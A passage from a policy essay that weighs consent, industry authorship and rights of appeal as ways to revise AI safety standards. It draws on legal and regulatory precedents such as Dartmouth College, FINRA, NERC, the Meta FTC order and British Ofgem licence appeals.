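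An AI developer is weak compared with a government that can shut it down, but strong compared with the people its models might harm. If the most capable developers could each veto changes to safety standards, this would resemble Article 108 of the UN Charter, which lets any permanent member of the Security Council block amendments, more than the US Constitution's rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. A government that can make its licence compulsory also doesn't need to offer developers a veto to get them to participate.

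Sherman's argument is stronger for a small developer. Officials might single it out, though regulators can deal with that danger by applying each condition to every developer whose models pose the same risk. Larger rivals might also lobby for conditions that only they can afford. That is harder to deal with, because a rule can cover everyone and still favor companies with large legal departments.

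### Charters and hydropower licences

American law once treated some charters, such as Dartmouth College's royal charter of 1769, as contracts that a state couldn't change alone. According to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), the trustees removed the college's president in 1815, and his efforts to return led New Hampshire's legislature to amend the charter. A new board reappointed him, but the old trustees refused to recognise the new board, and for a time two rival colleges operated with their own students and teachers.

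The US Supreme Court sided with the old trustees in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that the charter was a contract because donors had given property in reliance on it. The Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts, so the legislature couldn't materially alter the charter without the college's consent.

Justice Joseph Story agreed, but he wrote in a separate opinion that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when it granted one, as Cotter explains in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819)*. States began to get around the decision by reserving this power, first in individual charters and then in general laws and state constitutions. A company that accepted such a charter agreed to later changes before it knew what they would be.

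The reserved power was broad enough that in *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1882), listed in Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal a freight railway's charter altogether. The shareholders kept their rights in the company's property, so the state could end its permission to operate without confiscating its assets. The court had said in *Shields v. Ohio* (1877) that amendments to a charter must be reasonable and made in good faith.

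Similarly, a hydropower licence under section 6 of the Federal Power Act can last up to fifty years, and the federal energy regulator and the licence holder can alter it only by mutual agreement, after thirty days' public notice. This gives the dam's owner strong protection, but the river can change a great deal before the licence expires.

The regulator therefore writes reopener clauses into licences when it issues them. A typical clause lets the regulator order reasonable changes to the dam or its operation to protect fish and wildlife, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The owner accepts the clause along with the licence, so the regulator doesn't need fresh consent to use it.

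A reopener clause covers only the subjects its drafters thought of. A clause about fish doesn't let the regulator address a hazard to people downstream, though another clause might. The regulator may also choose not to use a reopener. In *California Sportfishing Protection Alliance v. FERC* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a reopener clause didn't by itself oblige the regulator to consult wildlife officials about threatened salmon. An AI regulator would likewise have to act on certain evidence only if the licence or the law behind it required it to.

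The length of the licence matters too, because the holder's veto normally ends when the licence does. A one-year AI licence with a consent requirement would delay a new condition by at most a year, provided the old terms didn't continue during renewal talks. Under hydropower law, however, if a licence expires before the regulator has decided on a new one, the owner gets annual licences on the old terms, which gives it a reason to prolong the process.

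### Meta's privacy order

Even when a company consents in advance, years of argument can follow. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to a privacy order to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC later accused the company of breaking that order, and in 2020 the company accepted a stricter one and a $5 billion penalty.

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again, this time without Meta's agreement. The new terms would strictly limit what Meta could do with data from children and teenagers, and would bar it from releasing new or modified products until an outside assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps.

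Meta argued that the order was a contract, so the FTC couldn't change it alone. The FTC rejected this in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025). It relied on a statute that lets it modify its orders, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, when circumstances have changed or the public interest requires it. It also cited a clause in Facebook's 2011 settlement agreement, which allowed the resulting order to be changed in the same way as other FTC orders. Meta replied that the clause was missing from the 2020 documents. The FTC answered that the 2011 agreement was still in force, and that the FTC could modify the order even without the clause.

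The FTC was ruling on its own authority, so the courts' view matters more, and they haven't yet settled the question. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while Meta appealed. The court rejected the contract argument because "there is no contract", only an administrative order. It also thought Meta might have agreed to the modification procedure when it agreed to the 2020 order. But this was a preliminary ruling on whether Meta was likely to win.

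In a separate case, *United States v. Facebook, Inc.* (2025), a different panel of the same court reached a decision more helpful to Meta. The 2020 settlement consisted of a court order with an FTC order attached. The panel called the court order "essentially a contract" and held that the FTC's order was part of it, so the district court had kept jurisdiction over both. The panel didn't decide whether the FTC could change the terms without Meta's agreement, and sent that question back to the district judge.

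Meta then asked the judge again to block the FTC. According to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026), the government replied that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law let the FTC modify its own orders. In November 2026, three and a half years after the FTC proposed the changes, Meta's lawyer was still telling the judge that the court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, 2026).

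Some of this was avoidable, because a regulator can repeat the reopener clause each time it revises a licence and keep the conditions out of any court settlement that might put a judge in charge of changing them.

### What AI developers have at stake

The commitment argument is strongest for assets that are expensive, long-lived and useless for anything else. AI developers' assets fit that description unevenly.

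| Asset | Can the developer get its money back? | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre and power supply | Partly, by selling or leasing them | Decades for the building |
| Chips | Partly, by using them for other work or renting them out | Several years |
| Trained model | Very little, if the rules forbid its use | Often a year or two |
| Safety tests designed for one rule | Almost nothing | Until the rule changes |

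A data centre is less exposed than a dam because it can run other models or ordinary business software. Suppose the firm in the earlier example could recover 80 of its 100 by selling the plant, instead of 20. The government could then add costs of only 70 before the firm closed, and the firm would lose at most 20. It would build as long as it thought the chance of that loss was below about 71%, up from 38%.

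That example assumes the developer can find a buyer for its chips. If a new rule applies to every AI developer at once, many of them may try to sell chips together, and prices will fall. Developers that rent their computing can avoid part of this risk, unless they have signed contracts that commit them to paying for years.

The trained model is the clearest sunk cost. A developer could spend months and a great deal of money on a training run, and the regulator could then change the release conditions just before it finishes. But developers soon replace their models with better ones, so they need protection for months rather than the decades a dam owner needs. Giving developers time to adjust to new rules would cover much of the risk, with an exception for models that turn out to be dangerous. A permanent veto would let a developer block changes long after it had replaced the model the veto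 was meant to protect.

### Whether fair procedure gives the same assurance

Fair procedure here means that the regulator must give notice, publish evidence, hear objections and follow legal criteria that a court can enforce. These protections can't eliminate the risk of abuse, but they may reduce it enough for firms to invest. In the example of the plant with a resale value of 20, if the firm sees a 50% chance that officials will abuse their power and impose costs of 130, its expected profit is −15 and it won't build. If the courts would strike down four fifths of such abuses, the chance falls to 10% and the expected profit rises to 37, so the firm builds even without a veto.

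Consent also protects the firm from justified changes, and the investment argument is much weaker for these. Suppose there is no risk of abuse, but a 45% chance that the plant will prove so dangerous that the firm must spend 130 to make it safe. The expected profit is −8.5, so the firm again won't build. A veto would get the plant built, but only by letting the firm leave its neighbours exposed to the danger. If investors would fund an AI model only on condition that nobody could later make them fix it, the public may be better off without the model.

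Developers can fairly object that procedural protections do little if officials ignore them. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models give investors some reason to worry about this. But a veto is also a legal right, and a government that ignores procedural rights may ignore a veto too. Jamaica's licence reassured investors because they expected the courts to enforce it.

Independent regulators offer some further reassurance. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi, 2005) found that European governments set them up partly to make their promises more credible when they privatised utilities. An official who doesn't answer directly to ministers has less reason to treat a company harshly before an election.

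One advantage of requiring consent is that judges can apply the rule easily, since they can usually tell whether a company agreed to a change. Judging whether a new test for dangerous capabilities is reasonable is much harder for them, especially when experts disagree. If a court defers to the regulator on every technical question, it will miss some abuses that a veto would have stopped, but if it second-guesses the regulator, it may block changes the public needs.

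## The case for letting industry write and revise the standards

Government officials, like judges, find AI standards hard to assess. Few officials have trained a frontier model, and most people who have work for the regulated companies. Supporters of industry authorship would let those companies, or a body they fund, write and revise the standards while the government oversees the result.

A developer's engineers see a new capability before outsiders do, and they know which tests have stopped working. Supporters also expect a private body to revise its rules faster than a federal agency, which must usually publish a proposal, answer public comments and defend the rule in court. Supporters expect firms to comply more readily with rules they helped write, because the firms will have had a chance to remove unworkable parts.

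These advantages are real, but they depend on what the industry wants. A company that knows a test has stopped working may still not want a replacement that its next model could fail. A private body is quick only if its members want the change, and firms also comply readily with rules that require little of them. American brokers and power companies have written rules under federal oversight for years, and their procedures show what can happen when an industry refuses to revise a rule.

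### How FINRA changes its rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for US stockbroking firms, which pay for it. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes rules for an industry under government oversight. Its overseer is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most substantive rule changes go through these steps:

1. FINRA's staff draft the change, often after consulting committees of brokers.
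2. FINRA's board votes on it. Member firms elect some of the board, but governors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it. The firms themselves don't vote on ordinary rules.
3. FINRA files the change with the SEC, which publishes it and takes comments.
4. The SEC approves or rejects the change. It has 45 days from publication, which it can extend to 90, or to 240 if it opens formal proceedings. If it misses the deadline, the change counts as approved.

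Even if FINRA's board declines to propose a change, section 19(c) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC add to or delete FINRA's rules without FINRA's consent. The SEC must publish the proposed text and its reasons, and let interested people argue against the change in writing and in person. This backstop power lets a public authority impose a standard when the usual standard-setter fails to act. Brokers can't easily escape the new rule, because federal law requires most of those that deal with the public to belong to FINRA.

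The backstop has limits. In 1988 the SEC used section 19(c) to stop stock exchanges from listing companies that had reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990) because the rule regulated corporate governance, which Congress had left mainly to the states. A backstop for AI would need to define safety broadly enough to cover hazards nobody had foreseen when Congress passed the law.

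The SEC has used section 19(c) only a handful of times. This may be because FINRA and the exchanges usually act before the SEC has to, or because the SEC is too tolerant of them. We can't tell which from the number of uses, just as we can't tell from the seven uses of the Parliament Acts how often the Lords gave way.

Even a good rule does little if the body that wrote it doesn't apply it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, reported that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" and then labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG relied on public information, and it isn't neutral because it advises firms that litigate over securities. But Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has also said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay FINRA's fines than to comply.

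### How the power industry votes on reliability standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) gives industry more control, because power companies vote on its standards. Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people. NERC writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

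Anyone can ask for a new standard or a revision. A drafting team, mostly industry engineers, writes the text. Utilities, generators, power traders, large customers and others then vote on it in ten groups. At least three quarters of the registered voters must take part. NERC works out the percentage in favor within each group and averages the results, giving less weight to very small groups. The standard passes if that average is at least two thirds.

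Suppose all ten groups have equal weight. The three that would bear most of the cost vote 10% in favor, and the other seven vote 85% in favor. The average is 62.5%, so the standard fails even though large majorities in seven groups want it.

If the standard passes, NERC's independent board decides whether to adopt it and send it to FERC. FERC can approve it or send it back, and can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular topic, but it can't write the standard itself. Under the original procedure, voters could therefore block a revision that FERC had ordered by rejecting every draft.

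In 2010 FERC objected to this and told NERC to change its procedures. NERC adopted a rule, section 321, for cases where voters reject a standard that FERC has ordered. The board can call a public technical conference, have the draft revised and hold another ballot. If that ballot reaches 60% approval, as the draft in the example would, the board can adopt the standard. If approval is below 60%, the board can still have a draft prepared, consult the public and file the draft with FERC.

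NERC's board first used the rule in August 2024. FERC had ordered new standards for solar, wind and battery plants, some of which had worsened brief grid disturbances by disconnecting. Voters had rejected successive drafts of a standard requiring such plants to stay connected, and FERC's deadline was 4 November. The board held a conference in September, the drafters revised the text, and voters approved it in October. The final standard exempted some older plants whose hardware couldn't comply. FERC approved the standard in July 2025.

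Industry voters therefore had some influence on the content, but they could no longer stop the revision. The exemption may have been sensible, since replacing equipment at an old solar farm could cost more than the extra reliability was worth. It may also have been a concession to get enough votes.

NERC's record on speed is mixed. The standard for solar and wind plants took 21 months from FERC's order to FERC's approval. But after gunmen attacked a California substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard on physical security, and NERC did it in 77. An industry body can evidently revise quickly when a regulator sets a deadline and most members see the danger.

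### Negotiated rulemaking

In negotiated rulemaking, a US federal agency invites companies, campaigners and other affected groups onto a committee to agree on a draft rule before the agency formally proposes one. A 1990 statute requires the committee to be unanimous unless its members agree on another definition of consensus, so any participant can normally block the draft.

Unanimity is hard to reach even when everyone is fairly agreeable. If each of 20 participants independently had a 95% chance of accepting a draft, all of them would accept it only about 36% of the time. Drafters can improve the odds by removing whatever anyone dislikes, but that may leave the standard vague or weak.

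A refusal doesn't block the rule, though, because the agency can issue its own proposal. In 2013, for example, negotiators failed to agree on which career training programmes should remain eligible for federal student aid, so the Department of Education wrote its own rule and issued it the next year. Participants who expect this have a reason to compromise, unless they think the agency's version would suit them better.

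Supporters hoped that negotiation would save time and prevent lawsuits. Cary Coglianese, in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), found little sign of either at the Environmental Protection Agency. Its negotiated rules took 2.8 years on average, compared with 3.0 years for other rules. Opponents challenged half of the 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with 26% of the agency's significant rules generally.

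Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules faced challenges at the ordinary rate of 26%, chance alone would produce six or more challenges out of twelve about 6% of the time. But the figures are evidence against the claim that negotiation greatly reduces litigation.

Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had measured the time badly and had counted minor disputes as attacks on the whole agreement. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) interviewed people involved in eight negotiated and six conventional rules at the same agency, and found that those who had negotiated had a higher opinion of the process and had learned more from it. That is a real benefit, although agencies tend to choose negotiation when they expect agreement. Participants' satisfaction also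 doesn't show that a rule protects the public or that firms obey it.

| Arrangement | Who votes on a change | What the public authority can do if industry refuses |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its board, with a majority from outside the industry | The SEC can amend the rules itself |
| NERC | Industry and other voters, then an independent board | FERC can order a standard on the topic, and NERC's board can override a failed ballot |
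| Negotiated rulemaking | Every participant, normally by unanimity | The agency can propose its own rule |

In all three cases, somebody can act after the industry refuses. Proposals to give AI developers a similar role often leave this part out.

### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed a US standards body modelled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of the money, and the body would need enough to hire good engineers and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to use and modify.

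The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

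Hassabis wants the body to update its tests "perhaps quarterly to start", and to replace any that have saturated. That is about as often as Casper and colleagues want regulators to review compute thresholds, and much faster than NERC usually manages. The body would consult developers on the early tests but later write its own and keep them secret. Secrecy would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass a particular test, though it wouldn't stop tests from saturating as models improve.

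He doesn't specify how many seats the developers would have, how the board would vote, or whether a public authority could impose a test the board had rejected. These details would determine whether developers could block a new test.

During the voluntary stage, a developer wouldn't need any seats to avoid a new test it disliked, because it could decline to submit its model. It might also argue that the tests weren't yet reliable enough to become compulsory, and the companies with the most to lose would have the best access to evidence of the tests' flaws. According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear and precise plan for making it mandatory. A fixed date would prevent companies from postponing the change by disputing the tests.

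Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Their support is only weak evidence for the plan, because the alternative might have been direct government regulation. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said he preferred the plan for roughly that reason.

### Who should pay for writing the standards

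FINRA's critics often point out that brokers fund it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), a reply to Hassabis, compared an industry-funded AI body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA's majority of outside governors is meant to prevent this kind of conflict, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warned that such governors can develop conflicts of their own, so that the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

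One proposal would split the work into three parts, each funded differently. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers could pay for shared testing equipment and software. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations, perhaps a research organisation that can handle classified material paired with a civil rights group.

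This would let developers contribute money and engineering without paying the people who decide how strict a test should be. But developers could still have some influence over the tests, because evaluators may find it hard to require a test that the developer-funded software can't run. Nguyen and colleagues also don't identify who would supply the neutral funding. A government could cut its grant, and some of the richest charitable donors interested in AI made their money from it.

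A compulsory levy would be another option. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee company auditors. Public companies pay most of its costs through a mandatory fee, and the SEC approves its budget, so an audit firm can't cut off the money when it dislikes a new standard. If AI developers paid a similar fee, they would still be funding their own rules, but they couldn't threaten to withdraw the money.

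Control of access to models matters as well as control of money. Nguyen and colleagues point out that outside evaluators now get access one release at a time, and only if the company allows it. They want each agreement to combine several years of funding with access to models, including those the company uses only internally, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either. Even a body free to write any standard it liked would struggle to revise it without seeing the latest models.

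### Opt-in private governance

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI policy researcher Dean Ball proposes letting private regulators compete for developers' business. A government commission would license several regulators, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue it for harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

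Each private body would revise its own standards, and no developer would have a vote. But a developer could switch to another body or leave the scheme, which would give it some power over revisions.

Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth 10 a year to a developer, and meeting the current standard costs it 6. If there is only one private body, it can tighten the standard until meeting it costs 10 before the developer leaves. If a second body offers the same protection for 7 and switching is free, the developer will move as soon as the first body's standard costs more than 7. Competition therefore prevents the first body from raising the cost from 7 to 10 without losing the developer.

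Ball's proposal includes a safeguard against a race to the bottom. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses its protection. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that the laxer body will lose its licence in a given year. That body's protection is then worth 8 to the developer instead of 10, so the expected gain after its fee of 7 is 1. The stricter body can now charge up to 9 before the developer prefers its rival.

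This safeguard would work better against negligence than against slow updates. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. Keeping last year's saturated tests might not count as serious misconduct, and the commission would lack the broad rulemaking power to order an update. The commission could refuse to renew the private body's licence at the next periodic review, but until then developers would be held only to the old standard.

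A developer that left the scheme would still face ordinary lawsuits, so the reversion point isn't quite "no rule". This could make the scheme stronger over time, because protection from lawsuits becomes more valuable as models become capable of more harm, and developers should be willing to accept stricter standards to keep it. But the developers with the most dangerous models would gain most from the protection, and their victims would lose the right to sue.

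Ball drew on an earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, every firm would have to choose a licensed regulator but could switch to another. A firm could not threaten to leave the system altogether, but it could still threaten to move to a laxer regulator.

### Company frameworks

A developer that writes its own safety framework can change it without anyone else's agreement. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another senior officer proposed changes, and the board approved them. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, but it didn't need the Trust's consent. No regulator, customer or member of the public had a vote.

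Anthropic used this freedom in February 2026 to rewrite its safety policy, which had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new policy dropped that promise, and the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also made published risk reports central. METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence on automated research came from reviewing one of these reports.

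A reasonable defence of the change is that if a company pauses while equally capable rivals carry on, it may lose customers and influence without making anyone much safer. But that is a reason to want a rule that covers all the rivals, so that no company has to choose between its promise and its business. It gives little support to letting each company decide alone when keeping its promise hurts its business too much.

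One clear advantage of self-written frameworks is that a company can tighten its own within days of finding a problem, without waiting for a committee or its competitors. A law that set a minimum standard could preserve that speed, because companies would remain free to go further. Some states now require developers to publish their frameworks but leave most of the content to them.

### The White House accord

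In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an external auditor, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but it has no amendment procedure like the Constitution's Article V. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include only two statements about future changes. The companies will meet to "establish standards and best practices", and "it may make sense to codify these steps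 into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The accord sets no voting rule or deadline for these changes. Since it isn't legally enforceable, a company that disliked a new standard could decline to follow it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord's flexibility but noted that nobody is assigned to decide whether a company's controls are "robust", as the accord requires. Smaller developers also had no say in standards that courts might later treat as normal practice for the whole industry. Cato pointed out that the FTC could take action against a company that broke its public promises. That would give the accord some force, but it would do more to enforce existing promises than to improve them.

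The government and the companies agreed on the first additions to the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and set dates for carrying out the accord. By the end of the month, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and would "aim" to have its board committee meet. These deadlines are useful, and they were set little more than two months after the signing. But they fill in commitments the companies had already made, so they don't show what would happen if the government wanted something the companies opposed.

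### What became of the standards body

For a while, the Trump administration seemed likely to create something like the body Hassabis wanted. Three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, under which the SEC would oversee the regulator. Section 19(c) concerns the rules of securities bodies, so Congress would probably have had to pass a new law to give the SEC a similar power over AI standards.

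Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the leading developers, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The accord that Trump signed in September relied instead on each company's own controls. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due by early February 2027, and it could revive the proposal for a self-regulatory organisation. As of early December, there was no public sign that the administration had created one.

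Developers have meanwhile tried to shape legislation directly. Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular outside reviews. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

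Congress can rewrite any part of the bill before passing it, so Anthropic has no veto over it. Revising it afterwards would be harder. If the $1 billion figure or the list of three hazards turned out to be wrong, the department couldn't correct it alone, and the companies would have another chance to lobby Congress against the change.

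## The case for replacing consent with a right of appeal

A right of appeal protects a company from bad revisions without letting it stop good ones. The regulator makes the change, and a company that objects has to persuade an independent body that the decision was wrong. This gives investors some of the assurance described in the commitment argument, but the company can no longer block a change by refusing consent. British electricity licensing is a good test of the idea because the industry had a consent rule until 2011 and has had a right of appeal since then.

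### The British consent rule

When Britain privatised its electricity industry, it controlled the new companies mainly through licences. Under section 11 of the *Electricity Act 1989*, the regulator could change a company's licence only with the company's consent. The regulator also had to publish its reasons, allow at least 28 days for objections, and drop the change if a minister told it to. If the company refused, the regulator's only other option was to refer the matter to the competition authority, which would investigate whether the public interest was at risk.

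Many companies held licences with the same standard conditions, and getting each of them to agree to every change would have been slow. Parliament therefore let the regulator, by then called Ofgem, change those conditions for everyone unless enough companies objected. Under *The Electricity and Gas (Modification of Standard Conditions of Licences) Order 2003* (2003), a change failed if objectors made up at least 20% of the affected licence holders, either by number or weighted by market share. Hansard (2003) records the government's view that this would permit "sensible evolution" of the conditions while protecting companies that objected. Ofgem's *Guidance on modifying the standard licence conditions of gas and electricity licences* (2003) called the limit the "blocking minority threshold".

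If 30 companies held the relevant licence, six small ones could block a change that the other 24 wanted. A company with a fifth of the market could block it alone.

Ofgem made 97 changes to standard conditions between 2003 and 2011, and companies blocked four, or about 4%, according to *Proposals for implementation of licence modification appeals under the EU Third Package* (2011), an assessment by Britain's energy department, DECC. The figure leaves out any changes that Ofgem weakened or abandoned because it expected companies to block them, and DECC thought Ofgem might already be designing its proposals to avoid a block.

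Ofgem could have referred the four blocked changes to the Competition Commission, the competition authority at the time, and the companies had no legal power beyond forcing it to seek that second opinion. But it made no references in those years, so it had to revise the proposals or drop them. A reference generally took 6 to 12 months, and DECC's estimates imply that each one would have cost everyone involved about £1.8 million.

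### The 2011 reform

The main pressure for reform came from EU energy law, which required national regulators to be able to make decisions autonomously and gave affected companies a right of appeal. The British government concluded that the consent rule might breach these requirements. New regulations removed section 11 from the *Electricity Act 1989* on 10 November 2011.

DECC expected the reform to cost £13.7 million more than it saved over 21 years, mainly because appeals would be more common than references had been. It still supported the reform because of benefits it couldn't price, such as better decisions and fairer treatment of small companies.

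A change to a licence now goes through these steps under the *Electricity Act 1989*:

1. Ofgem publishes the proposed change, its effect and the reasons for it. It sends copies to the affected licence holders, the responsible minister and two consumer bodies, and allows at least 28 days for responses.
2. During that time, the minister can order Ofgem not to make the change.
3. Ofgem considers the responses and publishes its decision, explaining how it took them into account.
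4. Anyone entitled to appeal has 20 working days to ask for permission.
5. The change takes effect on the date Ofgem has set, normally at least 56 days after it published the decision.

The process takes at least 84 days, plus the time Ofgem needs to consider the responses. That would be too slow for fixing a dangerous flaw in an AI model. The Act now has an exception that lets some changes take effect sooner, and the appeal body can later stop them from applying if necessary. The minister also kept a veto after the reform, so a company that can no longer refuse a change can still lobby the minister to block it.

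### What an appeal can cover

Appeals go to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which took over from the Competition Commission in 2014. The *Electricity Act 1989* allows appeals by the companies whose licences would change, other licence holders with a material interest, bodies that represent them, and the two consumer bodies. The CMA can refuse permission to appeal only if the decision doesn't materially affect the people concerned, or if the appeal is trivial, vexatious or has no reasonable prospect of success.

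The CMA can allow an appeal only if Ofgem's decision was wrong in at least one of five ways:

- Ofgem failed to consider its legal duties properly.
- It gave those duties the wrong weight.
- It made an error of fact.
- The change won't have the effect Ofgem said it would.
- The decision was wrong in law.

A company can argue on appeal that Ofgem got its facts wrong or gave too little weight to one of its duties. This goes well beyond ordinary judicial review, in which a court mainly asks whether an official acted lawfully and rationally.

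If the CMA rejects the appeal, it must confirm Ofgem's decision. If it allows the appeal, it can cancel the decision, send it back to Ofgem with directions, or both. In price disputes it can also substitute its own decision. It must decide within four months of granting permission to appeal, or six for a price control, and can take one more month if there are special reasons.

An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the change. Under the *Electricity Act 1989*, the company has to ask for a suspension when it asks for permission to appeal, and Ofgem must have a chance to respond. The CMA can grant the suspension only if the company or the affected consumers would otherwise face significant costs before the ruling and "the balance of convenience" doesn't favor letting the change go ahead. DECC explained that the government wanted to spare companies costs they couldn't recover, but didn't want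 to encourage them to use appeals as a delaying tactic.

The CMA must also decide quickly whether to suspend the change, within 10 working days of receiving Ofgem's response, or within 14 working days of the company's request if Ofgem doesn't respond. So a company can usually find out before the 56 days run out whether it has to comply.

### How companies have used the right of appeal

The main rounds of appeals came in 2015, 2021, 2023 and 2026. All concerned price controls, which limit what network companies can earn, rather than the general conditions that the 20% rule had protected. DECC had predicted about one appeal a year, with a range from 0.6 to 5. Companies have brought about 17 in fifteen years, counting each company's appeal separately, which is close to the central estimate.

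The grounds for appeal came from an earlier procedure, created in 2004 for changes to the energy industry's codes. A minister, quoted in a Competition Commission guide, called that procedure "a tightly constrained right of appeal". The government had expected between 5 and 10 of these appeals a year, but lawmakers had seen only two in the first six years.

In 2021 nine companies appealed to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) against Ofgem's price controls for the next five years. Ofgem decided on 3 February, the companies appealed on 3 March, and the CMA granted permission on 31 March and ruled on 28 October (CMA, *Energy licence modification appeals 2021*, 2021). The CMA made the companies argue their common points together, so it didn't have to hear the same dispute up to nine times. The companies won on some grounds, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *High Court provides clarity on the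 standard of review* notes, but the CMA didn't settle who should pay the costs until June 2023.

One of the nine, Wales & West Utilities, then challenged the CMA's ruling in the High Court. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 (Monckton Chambers, *High Court Upholds CMA Decision on Energy Price Controls*, 2026), about ten weeks before the disputed price control was due to expire. The price control had applied since April 2021, so the company gained nothing from the delay. If the rule had been on hold during the dispute, the delay would have amounted to a veto, because the dispute lasted nearly as long as the rule.

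The judge also commented on how wrong a decision has to be before an appeal can succeed. The CMA had looked for an alternative that was "clearly superior" to Ofgem's approach. Mondaq's *High Court Provides Valuable Guidance On Correct Test In Energy Price Control* reports that the judge thought this test was too strict, and that an alternative only had to be "materially" better. He didn't need to settle the point to decide the case, but later appellants are likely to rely on his view.

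Five gas distribution companies appealed in 2026. In its reply, GEMA, Ofgem's governing body, pointed out that the electricity and gas transmission companies had accepted their new terms. All five appellants objected to Ofgem's assumption that even the most efficient company could become 1% more productive every year. In August, the CMA's *Summary of provisional determinations* (2026) provisionally found that Ofgem wasn't wrong on any ground. The CMA issued its final rulings on 29 October.

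According to the timetable in the CMA's *Energy licence modification appeals 2026* (2026), Ofgem published its decision on 3 February and the CMA granted permission to appeal 56 days later, on 31 March. The new price control period began the next day, almost seven months before the final rulings.

### Water licences

Water companies kept their consent rule for another decade. The regulator, Ofwat, could change a company's licence only if the company agreed or if Ofwat went through the competition authority. The Environment Act 2021 let Ofwat change the licences of companies in England after consulting them, with a right of appeal to the CMA much like the one in energy. In 2023 Ofwat used the new power to require boards to take account of the company's performance for customers and the environment when paying dividends. A company might well have refused this change, because it restricts payments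 to its owners.

### Investment after the reforms

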